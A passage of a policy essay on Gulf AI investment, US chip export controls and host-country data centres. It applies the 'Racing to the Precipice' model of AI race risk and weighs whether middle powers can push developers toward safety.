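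Some members of Congress share these worries. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in May that the small number of chips approved for the UAE showed hesitancy in both Congress and the administration (Bhakta, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, 2026). In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills. The Chip Security Act, also moving through Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are licensed to be (Wired-GOV, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026).

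Soliman, at the same event as Adamson, saw the hesitation itself as the problem, because companies cannot plan around rules that keep changing. The two complaints are compatible, since published, stable conditions would reassure investors and preserve some oversight.

The November rule on remote access has since restored some American control over Chinese tenants. The critics' argument is also weaker for host countries, because the July rule changed nothing there. Just Security points out that a future administration could reverse the July decision, which gives Abu Dhabi a reason to behave well.

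### Spreading use without spreading development

A third view is that the Gulf's foreign projects mostly spread the use of AI. Vincent Charles, a management professor at Queen's University Belfast, told Hussain there was strong evidence that the Emirati government was carrying out its plan to become a leading market for AI and an infrastructure provider for the Global South. The UAE could fill both roles without building the strongest models.

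The evidence from host countries supports this reading. The only running machine with a Gulf partner is too small to train a frontier model but can run existing ones. Most planned sites are for cloud services or foreign tenants.

More use could still speed up the race indirectly, since developers spend some of what customers pay them on the next model. The host countries' contribution is tiny for now, and Gulf investments in the developers matter much more. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Soliman notes that MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have also invested in Elon Musk's xAI. These investments give companies at or near the frontier money they can spend on chips and researchers.

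### A model of the race

Another contender could make the race more dangerous even if it never won. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of why. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
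- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by being more reckless.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

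In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

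s = μ/(en)

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

The formula holds when μ is less than en. When μ is larger, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is one-half with two teams and two-thirds with three.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two kinds of race. In the fierce race, μ and e are both 1, so recklessness can make up for any lack of skill. In the calmer race, μ is 4 and e is 0.5, so skill counts for more and teams mind less if a rival wins.

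| What teams know | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 3 teams | Calmer race, 2 teams | Calmer race, 3 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 75% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 12% | 17% |

Adding a team usually raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. The exception is the calmer race in which teams know only their own capability. In that race, only weak teams take risks, and adding a third team makes it less likely that a weak team will win.

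Each extra team also adds less risk as the field grows. In the fierce race where nobody knows anyone's capability, a seventh team raises the risk from 83 to 86 per cent, a much smaller increase than the third team caused. Several companies already compete at the frontier, so by this reasoning one more would slightly raise an already high risk.

The model is most useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes one prize and one moment of victory and leaves out governments, chips and laws.

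### Does a host country count as another team?

Every team in this model has some chance of winning, which no host country has today. This matters because, in the version where all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team, divided by e.

Suppose e is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a newcomer with a capability of 0.1 joins, nothing changes, because it is no threat to the leader. If the newcomer's capability is 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1.

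Kazakhstan and Kenya are like the newcomer at 0.1. A larger site wouldn't change that if foreign companies rented it, because a company training its model at Ekibastuz would be the contender and Kazakhstan its landlord. The number of serious contenders would stay the same if an existing American developer rented the site, but it could rise if the tenant were a new developer or one that had lacked chips.

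France's Mistral is the most likely Gulf-backed newcomer to the AI race. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, estimated in an interview with Reed (2026) that a competitive frontier project by a group of allied countries would cost about $500 billion over four years and use roughly 3 million Blackwell-class chips.

That sum is ten times the size of MGX's first fund. The chips would draw about 8.6 GW, assuming 100 MW for every 35,000 chips. Firebird's licence for Kazakhstan covers only 1.5 per cent of that number. Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

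Gulf investors might reduce the danger in one respect, because a fund that owns shares in several rivals profits whichever one wins and so has less reason to want a reckless race. Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity always lowers the risk, and suggest merging projects or sharing discoveries. But MGX holds minority stakes, and there is no public sign that it has asked any developer to slow down or test more carefully.

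### Do exported chips slow American developers?

If Nvidia sells all the chips it can make, exports to the Gulf and to host countries leave fewer for American developers and could slow them down. Leicht told Reed that Nvidia's supply was limited and that a buyer could not just order 3 million Blackwells. H200 sales to China must not delay American orders, but the announcement of the Qatari deal does not mention such a condition.

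Soliman thinks electricity will limit AI more than chips will. If he is right, exports may not reduce the computing available to American developers. Suppose Nvidia has a million chips to sell and American data centres have enough power for 800,000 of them. The other 200,000 would stand idle in the United States, so sending them to a site abroad with power would increase the world's computing. If American data centres could power all million, each exported chip would leave them with one fewer to use.

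The quantities are small either way. World AI computing capacity was about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and it would add about 24 million during the year if it kept growing 2.6-fold annually. The table counts each exported chip as a Blackwell, worth 2.5 H100s, and compares each deal with that projected growth.

| Deal | Chips | Share of one year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Firebird's licence for Kazakhstan | 45,000 | 0.5% |
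| Qai's share of the Qatari deal, through 2028 | 100,000 | 1.0% |
| The whole Qatari deal, through 2028 | 300,000 | 3.1% |
| The reported Emirati quota, each year | 500,000 | 5.2% |

The Qatari shares could be too low. The Commerce Department values that deal at tens of billions of dollars, but 300,000 Blackwells would cost about $11 billion at ChinaTalk's price, so officials may have newer and faster chips in mind. The shares could also be too high, because the deliveries will be spread over more than two years while world capacity grows.

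Most of the chips in the two largest deals are for American companies, which can use them remotely. If American developers lost all 100,000 of Qai's chips in 2026, and no others, total American computing would fall by about 0.9 per cent. At the current rate of growth, the country would make that up in three or four days. A single developer whose order was delayed by months would be set back more.

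Gulf money cannot quickly increase the supply of chips, because new factories take years to build. In the short run, it adds computing only where it provides power or buildings that would otherwise be missing. The 200 MW in Abu Dhabi may add computing this way once it is running, although the war has probably ended the UAE's lead in building time. No site in a host country has done so yet.

### Can middle powers use their position for safety?

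In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries outside the United States and China can't use their markets, money or computing to make AI developers more careful, although some AI safety advocates hope they can. The EU's AI Act is the best attempt so far, and governments have repeatedly delayed its enforcement. Leicht expects that if a rule became a real burden, American developers would call on their government, which could retaliate through trade or defence. He also doubts that the United Nations can restrain an unwilling great power.

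Leicht adds that the attempt does harm, because American politicians come to see safety as a foreign plan to control their companies, and governments elsewhere distrust advisers who ask them to put global aims above national ones. He criticises advocates for hesitating to support European data centres for fear of adding another competitor to the race, a risk that Armstrong and colleagues model. He would rather they helped middle powers defend themselves against misuse and economic disruption.

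Leicht is persuasive on retaliation, but his case against advocates is weaker where a new developer could reach the frontier. In the model, a strong newcomer makes the leader less careful, and this would apply to a French developer too. European governments may still decide that having their own AI model is worth the extra risk.

Schwab and colleagues tested the sceptical view against the laws of twenty jurisdictions, and their findings mostly support it. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They also cite an argument that a company can provide extra documents in one market without changing its model, so strict rules there need not make the product safer elsewhere.

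Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model has given middle powers a rare chance to coordinate on crises. The EU, the UK, Japan, Kenya and others already share information about AI risks, though Chatham House concedes that this network was not set up for political action. Coordinating on a crisis is a more modest aim than constraining developers, and Leicht's objections apply to it less.

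The Gulf states have more to bargain with than most middle powers. They own shares in leading developers and host computing that American companies want to use, so they could ask for safety tests as a condition of investment or hosting. They could also attract developers by offering looser rules than other countries. There is no public evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has done either. G42 has to satisfy Washington by April 2027 to keep its chip exemption, so it has little reason to press for safety rules that the American government opposes.

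Host countries have less to offer. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in their sample. But Kenya has no large AI data centre whose loss would hurt a developer, so its main sanction would be to restrict access to its market.
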